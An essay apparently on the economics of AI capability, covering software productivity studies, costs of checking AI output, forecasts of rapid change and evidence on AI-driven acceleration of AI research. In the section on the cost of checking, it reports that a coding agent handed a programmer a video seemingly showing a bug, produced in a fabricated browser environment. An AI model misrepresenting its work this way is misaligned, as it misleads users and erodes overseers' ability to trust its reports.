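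Human studies could also lead us to overestimate the gains from superintelligence. A slightly more capable engineer's colleagues and tools can usually keep up, but if an engineer produced designs a hundred times as fast, the factory would still build them at the old speed. The studies measure small differences in ability among people working in surroundings suited to people, so we can't use them to determine whether a superintelligence would gain more from its ability or lose more to these limits.

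### What buyers pay for a stronger model

AI models avoid some of these problems, because a firm can give the same job to two models and compare the results. Customers' choices are also evidence, because they pay more for better models. In 2025, most AI use on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recommended a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most coding and knowledge tasks. This suggests that the extra ability isn't worth the extra cost or wait for most customers, although a shortage of computing power could also explain the advice.

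Greater ability can still improve results even when people choose a weaker model. Suppose one model costs $1 per job and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 95% of the time. Over 20 jobs, the stronger model costs $80 more and prevents one failure on average, so it is worth using only if a failure costs more than $80. A shop might reasonably use the cheap model to write product descriptions and the expensive one to change its payment system.

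Customers' choices also depend on what they ask the models to do. If most requests are for summaries and simple code, which several models do almost equally well, most customers will choose a cheap one. They may not yet have found tasks they would pay much more for, or they may not trust any model with such tasks.

Total spending on AI has the same ambiguity. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand for AI computing will grow fast enough to make up for falling prices. He thinks recent signs that spending is levelling off make it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. But when the elasticity of demand is one, spending stays flat as prices fall, even though customers get more work done. Spending is a better guide to whether investors in data centres will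 get their money back than to how much customers benefit. The number of people actively using AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

### More code, and a little more software

Firms have used capable AI most in software, where it has reduced the cost of work much more than it has improved outcomes. During 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code. The job took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of it, with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that means ten engineers for 18 months at $200,000 a year each, the old cost would have been $3 million. Even half that saving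 would be a big reduction in cost.

But a rewrite mainly gives users a program that does what the old one did. In September 2026, Narayanan still thought it was unclear how much AI had benefited software users. The economist DeLong likewise writes in *Programmer "Productivity"* that programmers are producing far more code, but he sees few signs so far of better software or happier users.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this gap for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. A commit is a saved change to a program, and a release is a version made available to users. The table gives the increase after developers adopted each type of tool along with the earlier ones.

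| Most advanced tool adopted | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines | 40% | 10% |
| Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer | 140% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents, which work until the task is done | 180% | 30% |

The gap is even larger for lines of code, which rose by 741% with interactive agents, while releases rose by only a fraction of that. But each type of tool added about ten percentage points to the increase in releases, so these rounded figures give no sign that the gains are shrinking as the tools improve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because an autonomous agent also does more of the work without a person, and later tools use newer models.

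The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, such as reviewing and distributing the program. That implies a θ of −3, a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's −1. If code and the later human work have equal weight, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 26%. The observed increases of 20% to 30% are close to this, but the equal weights are an assumption.

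*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also examined whether people used the extra software. From mid-2025, developers added new apps to Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store faster than before, and the number in Google's Play Store grew moderately. Yet across the four app marketplaces in the study, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. They may have been poor, or people may have had no time to find and try them. App store data also leave out some of the benefit. If a teacher uses AI to write a small program that plans her lessons, she benefits even if nobody else downloads it.

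Results for firms are similar. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data on 718 firms with about 700,000 workers. Coding agents increased the number of lines of code by 30%. The number of finished tasks and projects rose by a small amount that could have been chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. A simple count would miss a shift to harder tasks, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average.

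### The cost of checking

Chen and Stratton found that the gains were likely small because agents saved programmers time but took up more of the reviewers' time. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software development into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to write code, but developers were already spending only 9% to 61% of their time on coding, depending on the study. The paper also cites data from open-source developers who agreed to have their AI sessions recorded. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. When developers let the agent write code with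 little supervision, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these volunteers may not be typical.

They conclude that even instant and perfect coding would change little, because people stay involved in deciding and delivering for reasons other than capability. This is only partly convincing, because one of their reasons for expecting people to keep checking AI's work is that today's AI is unreliable, which is a limit on capability. If AI made far fewer mistakes, some of the checking would become unnecessary. The rest of their argument is about accountability, and depends on whether firms and lawmakers continue to want a person to answer for the result.

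Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), explains why accuracy alone can be misleading. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the others, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. Suppose a firm has 100 jobs that people do for $10 each, and an AI attempts them for 10 cents each with 70% accuracy. If the firm knows which 70 jobs the AI can do, it gives the others to people and spends $307 in total. If the failures are unpredictable, the firm has to check every job. At $4 a check, it spends $10 on the AI, $400 on checking and $300 on redoing the failures, or $710 in total.

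Raising the accuracy to 95% cuts the total to $460. Perfect accuracy would save another $50 if the firm kept checking, but $450 if it could safely stop. Whether it can stop depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With 99% accuracy and no checks, about one of the 100 jobs goes wrong. If that mistake costs the firm $100, the total is $110, compared with $420 with checks. If it costs $10,000, the firm should keep checking. Small improvements in reliability could therefore save little for years, until one makes the firm trust the AI enough to stop checking, which would save most of the remaining cost.

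The reliability of AI models has so far improved slowly. Narayanan reports that over about two years, the accuracy of leading companies' models rose sharply on two benchmarks, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measure of reliability includes whether an agent gets the same result each time, handles small changes to the task, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible damage.

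Costly checking can also make a stronger model more attractive. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt at a hard job and succeeds one time in ten, while a strong one costs $5 per attempt and succeeds six times in ten. If checking is free, each success costs $10 with the weak model and $8.33 with the strong one. If each attempt also needs a $4 check, each success costs $50 with the weak model and $15 with the strong one.

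A more capable AI can also make checking harder. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes how he asked OpenAI's agent Codex to deal with a bug and received a video that appeared to show the bug happening. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the video, which Luu discovered only when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. Luu thinks that AI has made it easier than ever to test software to a given standard, but that software seems to be getting worse. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) also links heavier use of agents to outages, quality problems and slower delivery. These are impressions from experienced engineers, and some of the decline may have other causes.

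The opposite can happen when checking is easy. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Paul Dix, who describes how AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months into reliable software that runs on millions of developers' machines. Engineers were translating an existing program into another language, so they could compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Dix argues that the achievement still isn't trivial, because a team that can build a good enough way to verify the result can get AI to produce very complex software. Most new products have no finished version to compare with, and the hardest question is often whether customers want them.

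Developers' own estimates of their gains are a poor substitute for such checks. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR could not reliably establish the current effect in later trials. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, it asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. These can differ a lot. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of 20, she has worked 20 times as fast. But if she would have been willing to spend only two hours to get the tool, it is worth only twice the time she spent on it.

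### Productivity and growth

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, or a little more than 1% during the quarter.

The faster growth is weak evidence that AI improves results. Consumer spending and business investment driven by AI infrastructure both contributed to the strong quarter. Building a data centre adds to output immediately, whether or not anyone later finds a valuable use for the computers.

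The productivity figure is more relevant, but it can rule out only large effects. If AI had doubled the speed of a tenth of all work during the year, businesses could have produced the same output in 5% fewer hours. That alone would have raised productivity by about 5%, and it rose by less, so AI had no effect that large. If software development makes up 2% of the economy and AI raises its output by 30% over three years, this adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The national figures are therefore compatible with a large improvement in software and almost none elsewhere.

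One explanation for the modest figures is that firms have been slow to use AI well, even though many people use it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in early 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than personal computers did, though probably fewer than 10% of people used it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan argues that using a technology is much quicker than reorganising work around it, and that this reorganisation has barely begun even in software. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the central steam engine and kept everything else the same, with disappointing results. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, so the whole factory could be rearranged.

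Bottlenecks could produce the same national figures even if every firm were quick to adopt AI. The best evidence for this is the software studies, where firms produced more code and then had trouble reviewing it. The bottleneck explanation overlaps with slow reorganisation, because a firm that reorganises well may remove the bottleneck, for instance by training more reviewers.

The benefits could also be real but missing from the statistics. If a free chatbot helps someone repair her own boiler, she is better off, but measured output falls because she no longer pays a plumber. Firms may also be investing in ways that statisticians don't count. If a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI and sells 5% less as a result, its measured productivity falls, even though the redesign may be worth a great deal later. Mismeasurement explains the software results less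 convincingly, because those studies counted commits, finished tasks and use of apps directly.

Finally, returns to intelligence could be low at most tasks. A firm that already writes adequate contracts may gain nothing from better ones. Customers' choice of cheaper models is consistent with this, but it could also result from high checking costs or a lack of suitable tasks. Even if returns are low at the tasks firms now give to AI, a stronger model might succeed at others that they don't yet attempt.

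### Data that could separate the explanations

National statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, because all four predict modest measured growth. An experiment inside many firms could do better. Researchers could randomly give some teams a weaker model and others a stronger one, and give half the teams in each group extra people to review the work. They would measure results for customers, such as how many problems the team solved and how often the product failed.

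If review is the bottleneck, the stronger model should help much more in teams with extra reviewers than in teams without them. If returns to intelligence are low, it should make little difference in either group. If firms need time to reorganise, the gains should grow over several years and appear first in firms that have changed how they work. If the statistics don't capture the benefits, customers should report better results and be willing to pay to keep them, even though the firm's measured output hasn't changed.

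Such experiments would have to be large. If the standard deviation of teams' results is half the average, researchers need about 1,600 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement. They need even more teams to detect that the stronger model helps one group more than another. The experiments would also need to include tasks that people can't do, since a stronger model may help most with those. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new model to see whether results keep improving as AI passes the human level, which they can't learn from studies of people.

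## What forecasts of rapid change assume

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, so anyone who forecasts what superintelligence will do to medicine or the economy has to assume how much its extra ability is worth. Grace's open question about headroom and Amodei's question about marginal returns together suggest a general argument that this value is unknown:

1. A forecast of AI's impact combines a view of how capable AI will become with a view of what that capability will achieve.
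2. Researchers have hardly measured what capability above the human level achieves.
3. Neither test scores nor differences among people can fill the gap.
4. The value varies from task to task, so a result for one task says little about the next.

If all this is true, forecasts of upheaval and forecasts of modest change are both less certain than forecasts of capability.

### Testing the argument

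Forecasts of rapid change usually combine several claims. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after that. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can still doubt that it will have changed much by 2035.

Capability and impact are harder to separate if forecasters define intelligence by its results. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, a forecast of much greater intelligence is already a forecast of much better results. Uncertainty about what better thinking can achieve then becomes uncertainty about how intelligent AI will be.

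Researchers have measured returns above the human level in some tasks. The returns were large in chess, theorem proving and predicting the shapes of proteins. In persuasion they came mostly from writing more and faster, and they haven't yet appeared in forecasting world events. But in most of these tasks somebody can check the result within months. Forecasts of rapid change depend on work like treating patients and running companies, for which there are no comparable measurements.

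Some forecasters do rely on differences among people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet the best in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. It concludes that AI somewhat smarter than people could add far more than extra copies would. However, luck can produce gaps almost as large. Suppose 10,000 equally able researchers each have one idea, with the heavy-tailed payoffs described earlier. The best idea is worth 177 on average and the median idea about 1.4, so the luckiest researcher looks about 125 times as productive as a typical one. Some of the real gap surely reflects ability, but we can't tell how much from its size.

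When tasks in an economy depend on each other, the ones that improve least hold back total output, and an unexpected breakthrough in one task doesn't make up for an unexpected failure in another. If total output were an ordinary average of many tasks, differences between them would cancel out, as differences between drivers do for an insurer.

The conclusion usually follows, because uncertainties add up. Suppose a forecaster is unsure about AI's capability by a factor of ten and, independently, about the value of that capability by another factor of ten. If both uncertainties follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster is unsure about the impact by a factor of about 26.

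But the conclusion fails when something other than ability determines the result. We can be surer that a superintelligence would draw at tic-tac-toe than that anybody will build one by 2030. In Benjamin Jones's formula, even infinitely productive machines would only slightly more than double the speed of research unless they also took over more of its tasks. In that case, someone could forecast AI's effect quite well without knowing how capable it will become. The argument applies best to tasks where nobody knows the best possible result or which bottlenecks will last.

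### Could quantity be enough?

The argument is mostly about the quality of thinking. A strong objection is that a vast supply of cheap thinking could transform the economy even if no AI ever thought better than a capable person.

Grace (2026), in *AI*, compares the development of AI to the invention of farming. She says people have so far gathered thoughts where they happened to grow, in human minds, and are now starting to produce them industrially. She expects this to be revolutionary because people use thinking for everything from walking round a coffee table to taking over a company. She thinks this would be good on its own, but worries that most of the new thinking may belong to AI agents whose values nobody knows.

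*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast AI research effort could grow. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI work that each unit of computing supports grows about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers of a given quality by 25 each year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. If AI and human research effort start equal, their total would be 13 times its starting level after one year and more than 300 times after two.

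How much faster progress becomes depends on how research effort turns into discoveries. If the only problem is researchers duplicating each other's work, so that quadrupling the effort doubles the rate of progress, then a 313-fold increase in effort makes progress about 18 times as fast. But suppose research also needs laboratories and materials, which don't become more plentiful, and the rate of progress is a harmonic mean with a weight of two thirds on thinking and one third on these physical inputs. The same increase then makes progress only three times as fast, and more thinking makes no noticeable difference.

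A threefold speed-up would still be an enormous change. Kording and Marinescu's model also allows for very large gains in output, and in that model it doesn't matter whether the extra intelligence comes from better minds or more minds. Low returns to better minds would therefore not be enough to show that change will be modest.

However, the objection assumes that many ordinary minds can do what the work requires. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that standard economic models of research make the same assumption, since they treat research as a single quantity. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, an implication Tadepalli finds implausible.

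Imas and colleagues examine what teams add to their members' ability. In their main example, workers need two skills, coding and writing, and a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on each. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would do better than either kind of worker alone, but a thousand copies of it would still have a competence of 3, because they would all have the same weaknesses.

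The benefit of a larger team also depends on how well its members coordinate. In the same example, if a team of m workers has competence L and coordination y, each worker produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

As the team grows, the middle term rises because members can divide up the work, but it soon levels off. The last term falls if y is below 1, because members must share their attention among more colleagues. The table shows the formula's results for teams with a competence of 5.

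| Coordination | Best team size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, as for human coders and writers | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 19.6 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 24.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 28.8 |

When coordination is above 1, larger teams always produce more per worker, and one giant firm staffed by AI can drive out its competitors. But the gain per worker can still be moderate. At 1.05, each worker in a team of a million produces about 57, roughly four times as much as a worker in the human team of six. Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is somewhat ad hoc, so these numbers only illustrate how coordination matters.

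Copies of an AI have some advantages when they work together. They can hand over all their working notes without losing anything, and they don't compete for promotion. But the evidence so far on teams of AI agents is mostly discouraging. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams failed at 41–87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood each other, lost information in handovers or checked results badly. In another study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Adding agents has also brought only about half as much improvement as letting a single agent think for longer. Some of these results date from 2025, and agents have improved since, but OpenAI's researchers still find that agents they train to cooperate often end up working separately.

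AI agents can do many tasks by working separately. Most of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results came from single agents, each working on its own problem, and a company could answer a million customers' letters in the same way. The quantity objection therefore holds for work that divides into independent jobs, but it is much weaker for work such as designing a jet engine, where thousands of decisions have to fit together. Nobody knows how much of the economy's work falls into each kind, or how soon AI agents will learn to coordinate. The value of a vast supply of human-quality thinking is therefore also uncertain, though there is less doubt that it would be large.

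### What the best-known forecasts need to be true

The forecasts in the table differ greatly, but mostly not about how intelligent AI will become.

| Source | Forecast | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | About a century of biomedical progress in a decade | AI does most of the work in biology and finds ways round slow experiments |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress in less than a decade | AI labour keeps growing very fast after it matches human labour, and more labour brings much faster progress |
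| Benjamin Jones's formula | Growth of about 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% | AI becomes infinitely productive at some research tasks but takes over no more of them from people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Organisations adapt slowly, and people keep essential parts of the work |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than most top professionals around 2050 | Nothing about what such AI would achieve |

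The figure of 2.6% comes from the case in which AI does half of the tasks that machines now do in research. Infinitely productive AI then makes progress 1.44 times as fast, and 1.44 times 1.8% is about 2.6%. Amodei's forecast requires progress to be ten times as fast. Jones already assumes the most productive AI possible, so the larger speed-up would have to come from AI taking over more tasks. If half of the spending on machines goes to equipment that AI can't improve, infinitely productive AI would have to take over about 78% of the tasks biologists now do to make progress ten times as fast. It would have to take over even more of those tasks to keep up that pace for a decade if discoveries became harder to make.

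That seems possible for an AI that can plan experiments, direct robots and analyse the results. But the calculation includes only costs. Waiting a year for a patient to recover costs a laboratory little but still delays the result. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on his claim that AI would shorten or replace such experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers all technology, not only medicine, and bases its forecast on the quantity of AI research effort. It does not estimate how much that effort would grow through AI becoming smarter than people. The paper forecasts that progress in the algorithms and computing behind AI training will slow from at least tenfold a year to about fivefold a year over the coming decade, and that gains will be much slower in fields that need expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. A century of progress in a decade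 could therefore mean several centuries of progress in mathematics but twenty years in medicine, where most people would notice it more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change depends on what work people keep doing. In a 2026 note about Anthropic's figures on its own use of AI, Narayanan predicts that AI could do 100% of the tasks in most thinking jobs without causing sudden change. People would still do the work that falls between those tasks, because it is hard to specify but essential.

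By Amdahl's law, this prediction is compatible with very large gains unless the remaining work takes up much of people's time, and a more capable AI might learn to do some of that work. He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole seems to have slowed down. AI could slow it further if everybody uses similar models and has similar ideas.

Capability forecasts alone can't settle these disagreements. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Someone who accepts those dates could still expect either explosive growth or an economy held back by physical work in the 2050s. The dates may also be too late, since forecasters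 have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as Naam (2026) points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

### When intelligence buys more intelligence

AI companies can observe the returns to intelligence more directly in recursive self-improvement than in most fields, because they test each new model in many ways.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models.

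The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

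METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check this guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the evidence could help other developers speed up.

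Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on its review of Anthropic's risk report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

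Such extrapolations depend on how the speed-up compounds, which one year of faster progress isn't enough to establish. Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the past year. If each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole infinite series finishes within a year. If each takes only 10% less time than the one before, the series takes nine years. If each takes the same time, progress stays at twice its old rate and doesn't accelerate further.

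Economists have tried to estimate the compounding directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more people or computing power if each one-point rise in the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. This threshold can be understood as each point making the next about 15% harder to gain. The economists estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

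Suppose the first point takes a month. With a return of 9%, each further point takes about 5.5% longer than the one before, and the twenty-first takes almost three months. With a return of 15%, every point takes a month. With a return of 20%, each point takes about 4% less time than the one before, and the gains would become infinite after two years if nothing else changed. A small rise in the return can therefore change progress from slowing down to speeding up, and Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the return has been rising. But Naam, who refers to the same paper's model, thinks the feedback would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

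Tadepalli splits the feedback into two parts: better AI can do a larger share of research tasks (capability), and it can do more work with the same computing power (efficiency). Neither is enough alone. If AI does 90% of the tasks and people do the rest, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only about 370-fold, given the bottlenecks he assumes. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, it must divide the same computing power among them.

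Tadepalli estimates a return for each part, which is the number of times that part doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The efficiency return applies to the supply of AI research labour, and the capability return applies to the ceiling set by the tasks that people still do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

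The efficiency estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. A return of 1.07 means doubling total research multiplies the supply of AI labour by 2.10, slightly more than the next doubling requires. A return of 0.9 would multiply it by only 1.87, and progress would slow. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that progress differ by about a factor of ten, so the 49% mainly reflects how little we know about it.

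The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train models and test ideas. If that is a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than in Tadepalli's simulations. In his model, an explosion could come entirely from AI doing more of the tasks, and doing them more cheaply, without doing any task better than the best people. So even these estimates are more about the quantity of work than about the value of superior thinking.

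Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending in work from November 2026. According to Smith's summary, they consider an intelligence explosion less likely because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, even as progress has accelerated, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's results. If each step costs 50% more than the last but a company doubles its spending between steps, it can take each step faster despite diminishing returns. An explosion with fixed resources is much harder than faster progress at a company whose resources are growing.

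Smith also describes Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics. AI improved suddenly at mathematics because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times, and Patel expects the same in AI research. The argument is persuasive for ideas that researchers can test on a small model in an hour. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Research on those ideas is more like drug development than mathematics, because testing a large model can take months and a lot of computing power.

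### Faster progress in AI, slower progress elsewhere

Smith has come to doubt that recursive self-improvement is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he says that AI's capabilities are already improving so quickly that AI in 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion in 2027 makes them improve far faster. On this view, an explosion mainly changes when very capable AI arrives.

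Getting superintelligence sooner helps less when other steps take time. If AI would otherwise need ten years to become able to design a cure for a disease, and trials would take another ten, an intelligence explosion tomorrow would only halve patients' wait, unless the AI also found a way to shorten the trials.

The abilities that improve fastest may also be of little use outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without learning much about managing a hospital. AI progress would then accelerate while most patients and businesses saw little change. METR's estimate doesn't rule this out, because it is based largely on tasks with clear answers. Mathematics may be an early example, since AI has solved famous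 problems while measured productivity has grown at an ordinary rate.

But the two kinds of capability are probably related. Better training methods have usually improved models at many tasks at once, and an AI that can do research could help collect the data needed to learn about hospitals. How long that takes depends on how much experience with real patients and staff the AI needs, because a hospital can't provide ten years of experience in a week.

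Even if broad capabilities improve just as fast, their value may not rise as quickly. Three curves were fitted to data on human workers. Between three and ten standard deviations above average, output rises by only 22 percentage points on the curve that levels off, but by 253 on the one that compounds. An intelligence explosion that took AI from the lower level to the higher in a month would therefore have a small effect if the first curve is right and a very large one if the second is. METR's measurements of how quickly AI moves along the curve don't show the curve's shape.

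Very fast progress could also make some outcomes worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology advances ten times as fast but people think no faster, they have a tenth of the time to consider each change.

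AI advisers could recover some of that time by comparing options and predicting consequences much faster than officials can. They would help most with decisions that governments are willing to delegate or can check quickly. A president deciding whether to go to war might still want several days, however good the advice, and the other side's AI might act sooner.
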